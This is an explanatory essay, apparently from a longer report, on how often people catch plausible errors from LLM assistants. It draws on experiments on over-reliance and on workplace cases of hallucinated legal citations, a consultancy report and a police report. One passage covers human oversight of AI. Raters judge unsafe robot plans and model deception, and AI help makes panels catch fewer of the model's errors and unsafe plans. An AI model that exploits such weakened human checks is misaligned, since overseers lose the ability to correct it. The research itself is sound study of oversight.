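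Friedman and colleagues planted errors only in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The conclusion contradicted that reasoning, so a careful reader could catch the error without outside knowledge. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". A false torque value usually doesn't contradict the text around it, so it should be harder to catch.

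### People ask about what they do not know

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, and that lack of knowledge prevents them from judging the reply. A mechanic, for example, rarely asks for a torque that he or she uses every week. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model in 82% of cases. Overruling it made their results slightly worse, because they were right on 33% of those questions and the model was right on 39%.

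*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowledge helps people resist an assistant's errors. Students answered two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The first conversation was always about a question on which the student felt confident. When the model disagreed, students gave up wrong answers 84% of the time and right answers 57% of the time.

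Students who knew the answer resisted more, although more than half of them were still persuaded. The difference disappeared on questions where they had little initial confidence. On those questions in the first experiment, the model persuaded students in 82% of cases when it argued for the false answer and 76% when it argued for the true one. A model instructed to persuade is harder to resist than one that has made a mistake. The model's arguments also mattered. In a later experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students to adopt a wrong answer, while a one-line hint with no reasons persuaded 17%.

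A veteran should therefore catch more errors than an apprentice, but perhaps not when a fitting is so obscure that the veteran has to ask the assistant about it. This knowledge can also fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% in the three months after their clinics introduced it.

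### Checking takes effort

In aviation and in monitoring tasks, automation bias leads operators to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. According to Bengio and colleagues, people may follow wrong advice because they miss signs that something is wrong or because they consider the machine's judgement better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely.

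They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The extra effort was in fixing the error, whereas the technician's is mainly in finding it, but both face the same choice between accepting what is on the screen and doing more work.

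Skipping a check can be a sensible decision based on a wrong estimate of how often the assistant errs. Suppose looking up a torque takes five minutes and always exposes an error, and a wrong torque causes four hours of rework. If the technician believes that one answer in 100 is wrong, a check seems to save an average of 2.4 minutes of rework, less than the time it takes. If three in 100 are actually wrong, as with the invented assistant in the earlier comparison, it saves 7.2 minutes and is worth making. Checks are worth less when errors are rarer, so a person who overestimates the assistant's accuracy will check too little even without being lazy.

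The four hours are only the technician's loss. If the bolt fails in flight, the pilot and passengers suffer most of the harm, and a tired technician at the end of a shift may not consider them.

### Silent errors do not teach caution

People value a tool less after they see it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference to the bids.

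At a reward of $0.50 per success, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 per attempt, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth $0.25. Participants bid only 6 cents less for the less reliable tool, although it was worth 20 cents less. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the difference.

These participants saw the target next to the result, and afterwards saw a summary of how many attempts had failed, but an ordinary user sees neither. If a tool makes errors in five of ten attempts and its user notices only one, the tool will seem 90% accurate to that user, who will presumably trust it about as much as a tool that really is 90% accurate.

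Jones and colleagues tested this more directly in their third experiment. Some students had four conversations with an assistant that was always right, and others had four with one that was always wrong. In every student's fifth conversation, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. The researchers randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

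| Students who adopted the final wrong answer | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect on whether students followed the fifth; the difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Students may have sensed that the assistant was unreliable, because in an earlier experiment without feedback they rated the unreliable assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the reliable one. Yet about 90% of those students followed each assistant on a question they were unsure about. The top row also shows a risk of feedback, since students who had watched the assistant be right four times were the most likely to follow it into an error.

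How soon people discover an error varies a great deal between jobs. A programmer whose code crashes learns about the error within seconds. A mechanic who uses a wrong torque value may not find out for months, and when a bolt fails, no one can tell from the broken part where the value came from.

### When people abandon a good tool

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they give up on an automated tool after seeing it err, even though it performs better than the alternative. Anthis and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people stopped using fairly simple tools after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than they judged human advisers. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for a machine's judgement over a person's. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, LLM advisers persuaded students 83%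 of the time and human advisers 65%.

The findings on over-reliance and aversion conflict less than they seem to, because trust changes when users discover an error. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mostly trusted the assistant from the start and became wary only when they learned that it had been wrong. Users are therefore likely to over-rely on an assistant when its errors stay hidden, they know little about the subject and checking takes time, but they are likely to become averse to it once they see an error. Reliance also depends on other factors, including whether the task seems objective, whether users can override the result, and whether somebody has described the tool as a novice or an expert.

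Rule-based systems more often fail visibly, but users may be less satisfied with a visible failure than with a plausible error. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations less accurate than true answers. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made little difference when they were frequent. Participants also rated the other answers from a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those from a system that never did.

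Technicians who can choose between a lookup program that often prints "part not found" and an assistant that always gives an answer may well drift towards the assistant. They would leave the program because each failure delays them by ten minutes, and move to a tool whose worst failures they cannot see. This prediction is based on laboratory results, and neither study observed workers choosing between tools.

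## How many errors do people catch when tested?

To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, made the most direct comparison of silent errors and visible failures. In their study, 36 programmers each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent, an LLM assistant that edits the program file itself. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, contained a silent defect in two and visibly failed in two. Participants had to get each function past automatic checks before handing it in, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

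One task was to calculate members' balances from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silently defective code passed the checks but ignored refunds, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund had a balance of $50 instead of zero. In the visibly failing version, the function returned an empty result, the checks failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

The researchers had results for 71 silent defects. Participants noticed 32 of them, a catch rate of 45%, and fixed 28 (39%). Both rates are close to the 40% assumed earlier for the invented assistant, but they would have been very different with other defects. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts. They fixed the scheduling error in only 1 of 12 attempts. In that error, one wrong comparison sign made the program merge back-to-back classes.

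Few participants missed a defect because they had not checked at all.

| What happened to the silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
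| Participant fixed it | 28 |

Of the 39 defects that nobody noticed, 33 were missed by participants who had done more than the compulsory checks. General checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code, might not expose the refund error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, but a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds to think of that test.

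Participants also had little idea when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Time was a better guide than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

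Dissanayake and colleagues give no catch rate for the visible failures, writing only that participants "readily identified" them. The design made that almost certain, because nobody could submit a function until the checks passed, and the comment named the defect. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the design, and the experiment cannot show how often people overlook a less noticeable warning, such as a small amber light. It is still a fair model of the torque lookup, because a technician who reads "part not found" has no figure to set on the wrench.

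### Whether a failure makes people more careful

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants made extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed them better and understood the results better. One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tool may explain some of the improvement. The first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary work, where people don't usually get this kind of feedback.

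A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If this result is real, a visible failure offers little lasting protection, because at work the next answer after a failure is usually correct.

The group with a correct task in between had only six people, so the 9.1% is very uncertain. Participants also did about equally well overall whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in a round. That comparison is also imperfect because each person repeated the same order in both rounds, so people who met the silent defect first had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

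### When judging is the whole job

Those programmers were trying to finish a task, and people might catch more errors if that were their only job. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and stops the program if it is not. Each participant saw ten assertions written by older OpenAI models, about half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

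Participants rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But they still missed about half of the errors, even though they knew their task was to find them. Their average confidence in their judgments was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

### How an average can hide missed errors

Neither experiment shows how people would have done without the assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Many questions resembled tasks in supervising an AI system, such as deciding whether a plan for a robot was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. A panel's answer to each question was the most common answer among its three raters.

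Some panels of raters worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and usually filled in the answers for the raters to review. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own.

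| Panel accuracy | Alone, then with Sonnet's candidate answers | Alone, then with Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| All questions | 62.5%, then 61.7% | 62.5%, then 64.5% |

With Sonnet's help, the panels became much worse at correcting the model's mistakes, which it could not do for itself. An employer who looked only at the bottom row would miss this, because overall accuracy fell by just 0.8 points. Sonnet was right on about 65 questions in every 100. The panels' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on those questions, adding about 4.8 correct answers, and fell by 16.1 points on the other 35, losing about 5.6.

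The loss would be even harder to see in the average if the model were more accurate. With the same gains and losses, help from a model that was right 95% of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points, but the panels would still correct far fewer of its errors.

The most worrying result for safety is that panels recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe robot plans when they had AI help. Working alone, they recognised 89.7% of these plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Accuracy on the safe plans rose, as would be expected if help made raters more willing to call a plan safe.

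Seeing a list of candidate answers did little to help raters avoid errors. Raters did not know which candidate was Sonnet's top answer. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time on one question set and 16% on another.

The help may not have caused these changes, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random. The 20.6% figure is also not strictly a catch rate, because "wrong" refers to the answer the model gave in its own test, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two of the question sets, the model could search the web in its own test but not when it was helping raters.

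Differences between the groups still don't easily explain the whole pattern. Less able raters would probably have done worse on every kind of question, but these raters did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as people who rely on the model's answers would.

A more tightly controlled study found the same pattern in doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an LLM assistant's answer with its sources. The errors in those answers were the assistant's own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the assistant.

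The published counts imply that the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those cases (52%) before they saw its answer and in 31 (34%) afterwards. They kept their correct answer in 64.6% of the 48 cases, and they stayed wrong in all 44 cases where they had started out wrong.

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already half persuaded by the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously. A technician might similarly have taken the figure number that came with the Cessna assistant's wrong procedure as support for it.

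### Professionals with wrong advice

Participants in the studies by Shi and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues had little to lose. In contrast, the Boston Consulting Group consultants tested in 2023 for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) knew they could miss out on a recognition that counts towards their bonus if they performed poorly.

In one part of the study, 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers picked the task because GPT-4, then the most capable model available, tended to get it wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, on his blog One Useful Thing, that such a task was hard to find and that they wanted the model to give a "wrong,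 but convincing" answer.

Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received an introduction to writing good prompts were right 60% of the time. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, GPT-4 very likely caused the lower accuracy. At least one in seven consultants who would have been right on their own were wrong with GPT-4, as were more than one in four of such consultants in the group with the introduction. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

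The two AI groups also finished 18% and 30% sooner. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored the recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness, and they gave higher scores to the consultants who had used GPT-4, including those whose recommendation was wrong. A manager reading one of these wrong recommendations would therefore have had less reason to doubt it, and could easily have missed the error too.

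This was a single task, chosen to be beyond the abilities of GPT-4, a model that is now obsolete. On 18 other tasks within its abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model is wrong, but not how often a current model would be wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

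Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT recommendations named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If the second group also scored 90.5% on the three cases without errors, it scored about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice.

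The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some physicians in the flawed group might have failed without any advice too, so the result doesn't isolate how often wrong advice misleads a doctor who would otherwise have been right. Chanda and colleagues measured that more directly by recording each doctor's own answer before showing the advice.

### How much expertise helps

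In both studies that compared people with different levels of subject knowledge, those who knew more caught more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues asked programmers to rate their own skill in Python. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

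| Correct result despite the error | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers fixing a silent defect | 16.7% | 39.1% | 57.1% |
| Radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The figures for programmers come from six beginners and seven advanced participants, so the exact percentages mean little. But in both studies, experts did much better than novices and still missed roughly half of the errors.

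When the system's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists scored almost the same, between 79.7% and 82.3%. They differed only when it was wrong, so a hospital that watched its staff work with a mostly accurate system would have had trouble telling the novices from the veterans. The same could happen in a workshop, where an apprentice with a good AI assistant might tighten bolts as well as a veteran for months.

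Consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand problem. That figure combines people with and without GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether experience helps people reject a wrong answer from GPT-4.

In the programming experiment, people who often used coding agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did. The physicians in Pakistan had completed an AI course, but the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Neither result proves that experience with AI tools is useless, but an employer should not count a frequent ChatGPT user as an expert reviewer. For example, someone who knows engines is a better choice to check a torque value than someone who often uses ChatGPT.

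### What carries over to ordinary work

The percentages differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | Source of the errors | Share of AI output that was wrong | Correct result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Planted | 1 in 3 silently, 1 in 3 visibly | 39% (silent defects) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | The model's own, selected | About 1 in 2 | 49% |
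| Shi and colleagues | The model's own | About 1 in 3 | 21–22% |
| Chanda and colleagues | The model's own | 1 in 8 | 34% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | The model's own, on a task chosen to cause them | One task, usually wrong | 60–71% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted | 1 in 2 | About 62%, if the errors harmed only their own cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted | 12 in 40 | 20–46% |

A researcher who plants an error decides how hard it is to find, and the gap between 8% and 75% among the programming tasks shows how much that choice matters. A model's own errors are a better guide to practice, but they tend to occur on hard questions, which people also get wrong on their own. Even without help, the panels in Shi and colleagues' study were right on only about 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. A low figure in the last column can therefore reflect a hard question as well as misplaced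 trust, so the drop from people's unaided score is more informative than the figure alone.

Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a tool a workshop would buy. People who encounter an error in every second or third answer have good reason to stay alert, especially if they get feedback on their results. If only one answer in a hundred contained an error, they would probably check less and catch a smaller share of the errors.

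One study, by contrast, suggests that people can catch errors even when they are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung tissue samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2%, and only 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting its error. Pathologists examine the tissue themselves, whatever the model suggests. The model also does not work with language, so they did not have to read a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis.

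The effect of stakes is harder to judge. One programmer admitted to checking less because the tasks "felt low stakes", and a mechanic who knows that people will fly in the aircraft may well take more care. But the consultants had money and reputation at risk and still followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer. Real work also involves interruptions and deadlines that most of these experiments lacked. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues before their main experiment described time pressure as a reason to accept an answer without evaluating it.

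Evidence from real workplaces is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. The researchers found no detectable difference, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison could easily miss a few chatbot errors that doctors had adopted, and the researchers did not count how many wrong statements the doctors caught.

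The Swedish electrocardiogram study comes closer to real working conditions, because the doctors were treating their own patients. They accepted the computer's errors nearly half the time. The software was not a language model, but the result makes it hard to attribute the laboratory results to artificial tasks and bored volunteers.

An employer can therefore expect staff to miss a substantial share of plausible errors, experts to miss fewer than novices, and confidence to be a poor sign of which answers are right. The exact percentages will not carry over to other tasks. For a torque figure given on its own, the catch rate could well be lower than in most of these experiments. The programmers had the requirements and the code on the same screen, and the doctors had the case in front of them, but a technician who reads "65 newton metres" has nothing to compare it with until someone fetches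 the manual.

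## What harm have missed errors done at work?

The best public record of missed errors comes from legal work. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions by name and number, the other side has a reason to look them up, and judges write down what they find. If a lawyer cites a decision that an LLM assistant invented, the error may therefore be recorded in a published ruling.

### Invented cases in court

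Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court rulings on hallucinated material in 2025. By 23 November 2026 the collection held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that a case normally counts only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. However, the list includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

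Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The total is therefore not a count of errors at work. Coverage also varies by country. Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026 came from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

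The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But the latest figures may still rise, because the database apparently adds some rulings late. It grew by 150 cases between mid-October and late November, more than the total for the fourth quarter so far. Courts may also be missing subtler errors. Hicks points out that AI mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client, which nobody can find by searching for a case name.

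A case from April 2026 shows how errors can get past a well-resourced firm. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion containing some false citations in the New York bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, and the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed them. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell's own list of errors filled three pages with about three dozen items. Some were passages attributed to real cases that do not contain them, and others were clerical errors that the firm did not blame on AI.

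Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing containing hallucinated material even though it had the safeguards one would recommend. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and that the firm had a separate procedure for reviewing citations. In its letter to the judge, the firm admitted that somebody had ignored the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the invented material and other errors. The firm apologised and rechecked all its other filings in the case.

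Another firm, Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over invented cases, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. A client can lose far more. In February 2026 a New York judge entered a default judgment against a company called Affable Avenue, meaning it lost without a trial, because its lawyer kept filing false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) reprints part of the ruling. Even the lawyer's reply to the judge's first warning, drafted with AI, contained another faulty citation. The judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, so this case involved much more than a missed error.

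The Affable lawyer checked the citations by running them through AI programs. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, made a similar mistake in 2023. When the court questioned the cases they had cited, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Charlotin records a $5,000 fine.

### A false case that stood for five months

False citations have also appeared in decisions made by the state. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a child. The written record of the decision cited a nonexistent 2024 ruling, *R v J*, three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the prosecutor made the decision on 21 April and a chief prosecutor confirmed it on 27 April, but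 the child's lawyers did not receive the record until 7 October. They then found that the ruling was fictitious.

The prosecutor said the citation was a mistake and should have been to a real decision from 2009. The judges called this unsatisfactory but ruled that the error made no difference, because the legal principles in the record were not wrong. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the court did not say how the citation got there. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of the search as using an AI assistant, and could easily have overlooked a workplace rule about chatbots.

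The false citation went uncorrected for more than five months while only the CPS had the record. The prosecutor was already responding to it on 15 October, so the opposing lawyers must have found it within days of receiving the document. An opponent also found Sullivan & Cromwell's errors by reading the filing.

### A consultant's report

Consulting reports have no opposing side to check their citations. Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 for a 237-page review of an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, and the government published the review in July 2025. Neither Deloitte nor the department that commissioned it noticed that it cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

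Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors, according to an Associated Press account in Newsday (2025). Rudge first noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field. A reader who did not know Crawford's work would have had little reason to question the reference. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report, which disclosed the use of a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI.

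Deloitte repaid just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the price, according to CFO Dive. In the corrected version, the firm said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unaffected, though both had an interest in saying so (Fortune, 2025). Rudge considered the false judicial quotation more serious than the invented papers, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. But nobody has identified a welfare recipient who lost money because of the errors, and the documented harm is the refund and the embarrassment.

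### A football match that never took place

In the best-known British case, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on risks at public events, decided to ban supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The group acted on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police wrote that the club's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

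Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the report in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). A person at the force told the inspectors that the match was an AI hallucination from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, had told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a single Google search. He later apologised and confirmed that Copilot was the source, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database.

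The dates do not support the impression, sometimes given by press accounts, that the invented match caused the ban. The group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the match appeared in a written report for a second meeting on 24 October. Cooke found that the police had not mentioned the match in their earlier briefings. It could still have affected the second meeting, because the group's chair had asked for the report to consider the question afresh.

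The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, cites confidential evidence that some of the key police claims about violence at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated these claims to the advisory group and to Parliament. The events in Amsterdam tipped the police towards a ban. The published evidence does not show when the officers made the query, so it is unclear whether false AI output influenced the original recommendation.

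Checking a fixture list would have exposed the invented match in a minute. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the police assessment, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed. A false claim about troublesome visiting fans would have fitted those beliefs. The report had also partly bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose staff might have checked it.

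Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence* reports that Guildford retired early and that the acting successor switched off Copilot across the force. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The hallucination does not account for all of this. Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the same report, including exaggerated accounts of injuries and torn-down flags, and criticised the force for consulting local Jewish representatives too late.

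### Medical notes

Outsiders can check much less of what happens in a hospital or clinic. Suppose an assistant drafts the notes of a consultation and includes a penicillin allergy that the patient never reported. Only the doctor and the patient heard the conversation. If the doctor signs the notes without noticing the error, later doctors will read the allergy as an ordinary part of the record and may prescribe less suitable antibiotics for years. If the draft instead left out a real allergy, the error would be more dangerous and harder to spot.

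No opposing lawyer reads these consultation notes, and privacy rules keep them from the public, so researchers can find errors in them only by comparing them with a recording or a second account of the consultation. The primary-care chatbot trial did not count those errors. Older software still provides a firmer example of harm to patients. Swedish doctors prescribed unnecessary anticoagulants after it misread electrocardiograms.

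### Factories, maintenance and construction

Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any injury or near miss at a factory, workshop, chemical plant or building site to an LLM's false answer. The bolt tightened to 65 newton metres is a hypothetical example, and the Cessna assistant wrote its faulty procedure in a test, so no mechanic followed it.

Early research in factories focused on whether such assistants were useful and acceptable. In a 2024 study by Kernan Freire and colleagues, operators thought an assistant could help them solve production problems faster, but they worried about surveillance and felt it could not fully replace talking to a colleague. These opinions about an early-stage tool do not provide an accident rate.

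The absence of known injuries is some evidence that they are not common. Serious accidents at work usually lead to an investigation, so if false answers from LLM assistants were regularly causing serious injuries, somebody would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about rare accidents or damage that takes years to appear. Investigators of the Beechcraft crash could identify a wrong drawing as a contributing factor because the manufacturer's manual still contained it. But if a mechanic takes a wrong torque value from an assistant's answer on a phone and the workshop keeps no log, investigators will find an over-tightened bolt and may reasonably conclude that the mechanic made a mistake.

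### The errors that nobody reports

We know about the cases above because somebody caught the error. Most are court cases because courts are unusually good at catching this kind of error. An invented ruling is easy to disprove, an opponent gains by disproving it, and the judge's decision is often public. Even in law, the record is incomplete. Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a register of confirmed and suspected AI errors in UK cases, which had 101 entries in November 2026. Lee thinks these may be a small fraction of the total because many lower-court rulings are never published, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), from the Ukrainian legal news outlet Закон і Бізнес.

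Searches of published judgments can also find problems other than hallucinations. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer had asked Copilot to make a victim's statement as tear-jerking as possible, which is a different kind of misconduct.

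Checking everything, whether or not anyone has complained, gives a better estimate of the number of missed errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after LLMs came into wide use, and the study conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them.

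Scientific references are about as easy to verify as court cases, and papers often go through several authors, an editor and reviewers. But few of these people gain anything by looking up every reference. Most of the false references probably did little damage, since a paper can be right despite a bad citation, but they show how many errors can accumulate in professional work when nobody has a strong reason to check.

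The record probably understates both the number of errors and the severity of the harm. When an opponent finds a fictitious case before the hearing, the database records an error that was caught before the judge could rely on it. The most damaging errors may be ones that nobody has found, although this reasoning cannot establish that such damage exists.

### Is hallucination a small part of the problem?

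Charlotin thinks the number of court cases is small, all things considered, and that hallucinations are not a major problem. Hallucination may also account for only a small share of what goes wrong when companies use AI. Projects can fail because the tool costs too much, connects badly with other software or goes unused. The cases above also involved ordinary human error, such as the clerical slips in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion and the exaggerations in the police report.

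However, a company can count only the failures it notices, and it will notice a crashed program more often than a plausible wrong answer. Suppose its records list 100 AI failures, of which 8 were hallucinations. If staff caught 40% of the hallucinations and 95% of everything else, as in the earlier invented comparison, there were about 20 hallucinations and 97 other failures. Hallucinations then made up about 17% of all failures rather than 8%, which is still a minority. But the company would have the same records if staff had caught only 10% of the hallucinations, in which case there were 80 of them and they made up about 45% of all failures.

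## Can hallucination be eliminated?

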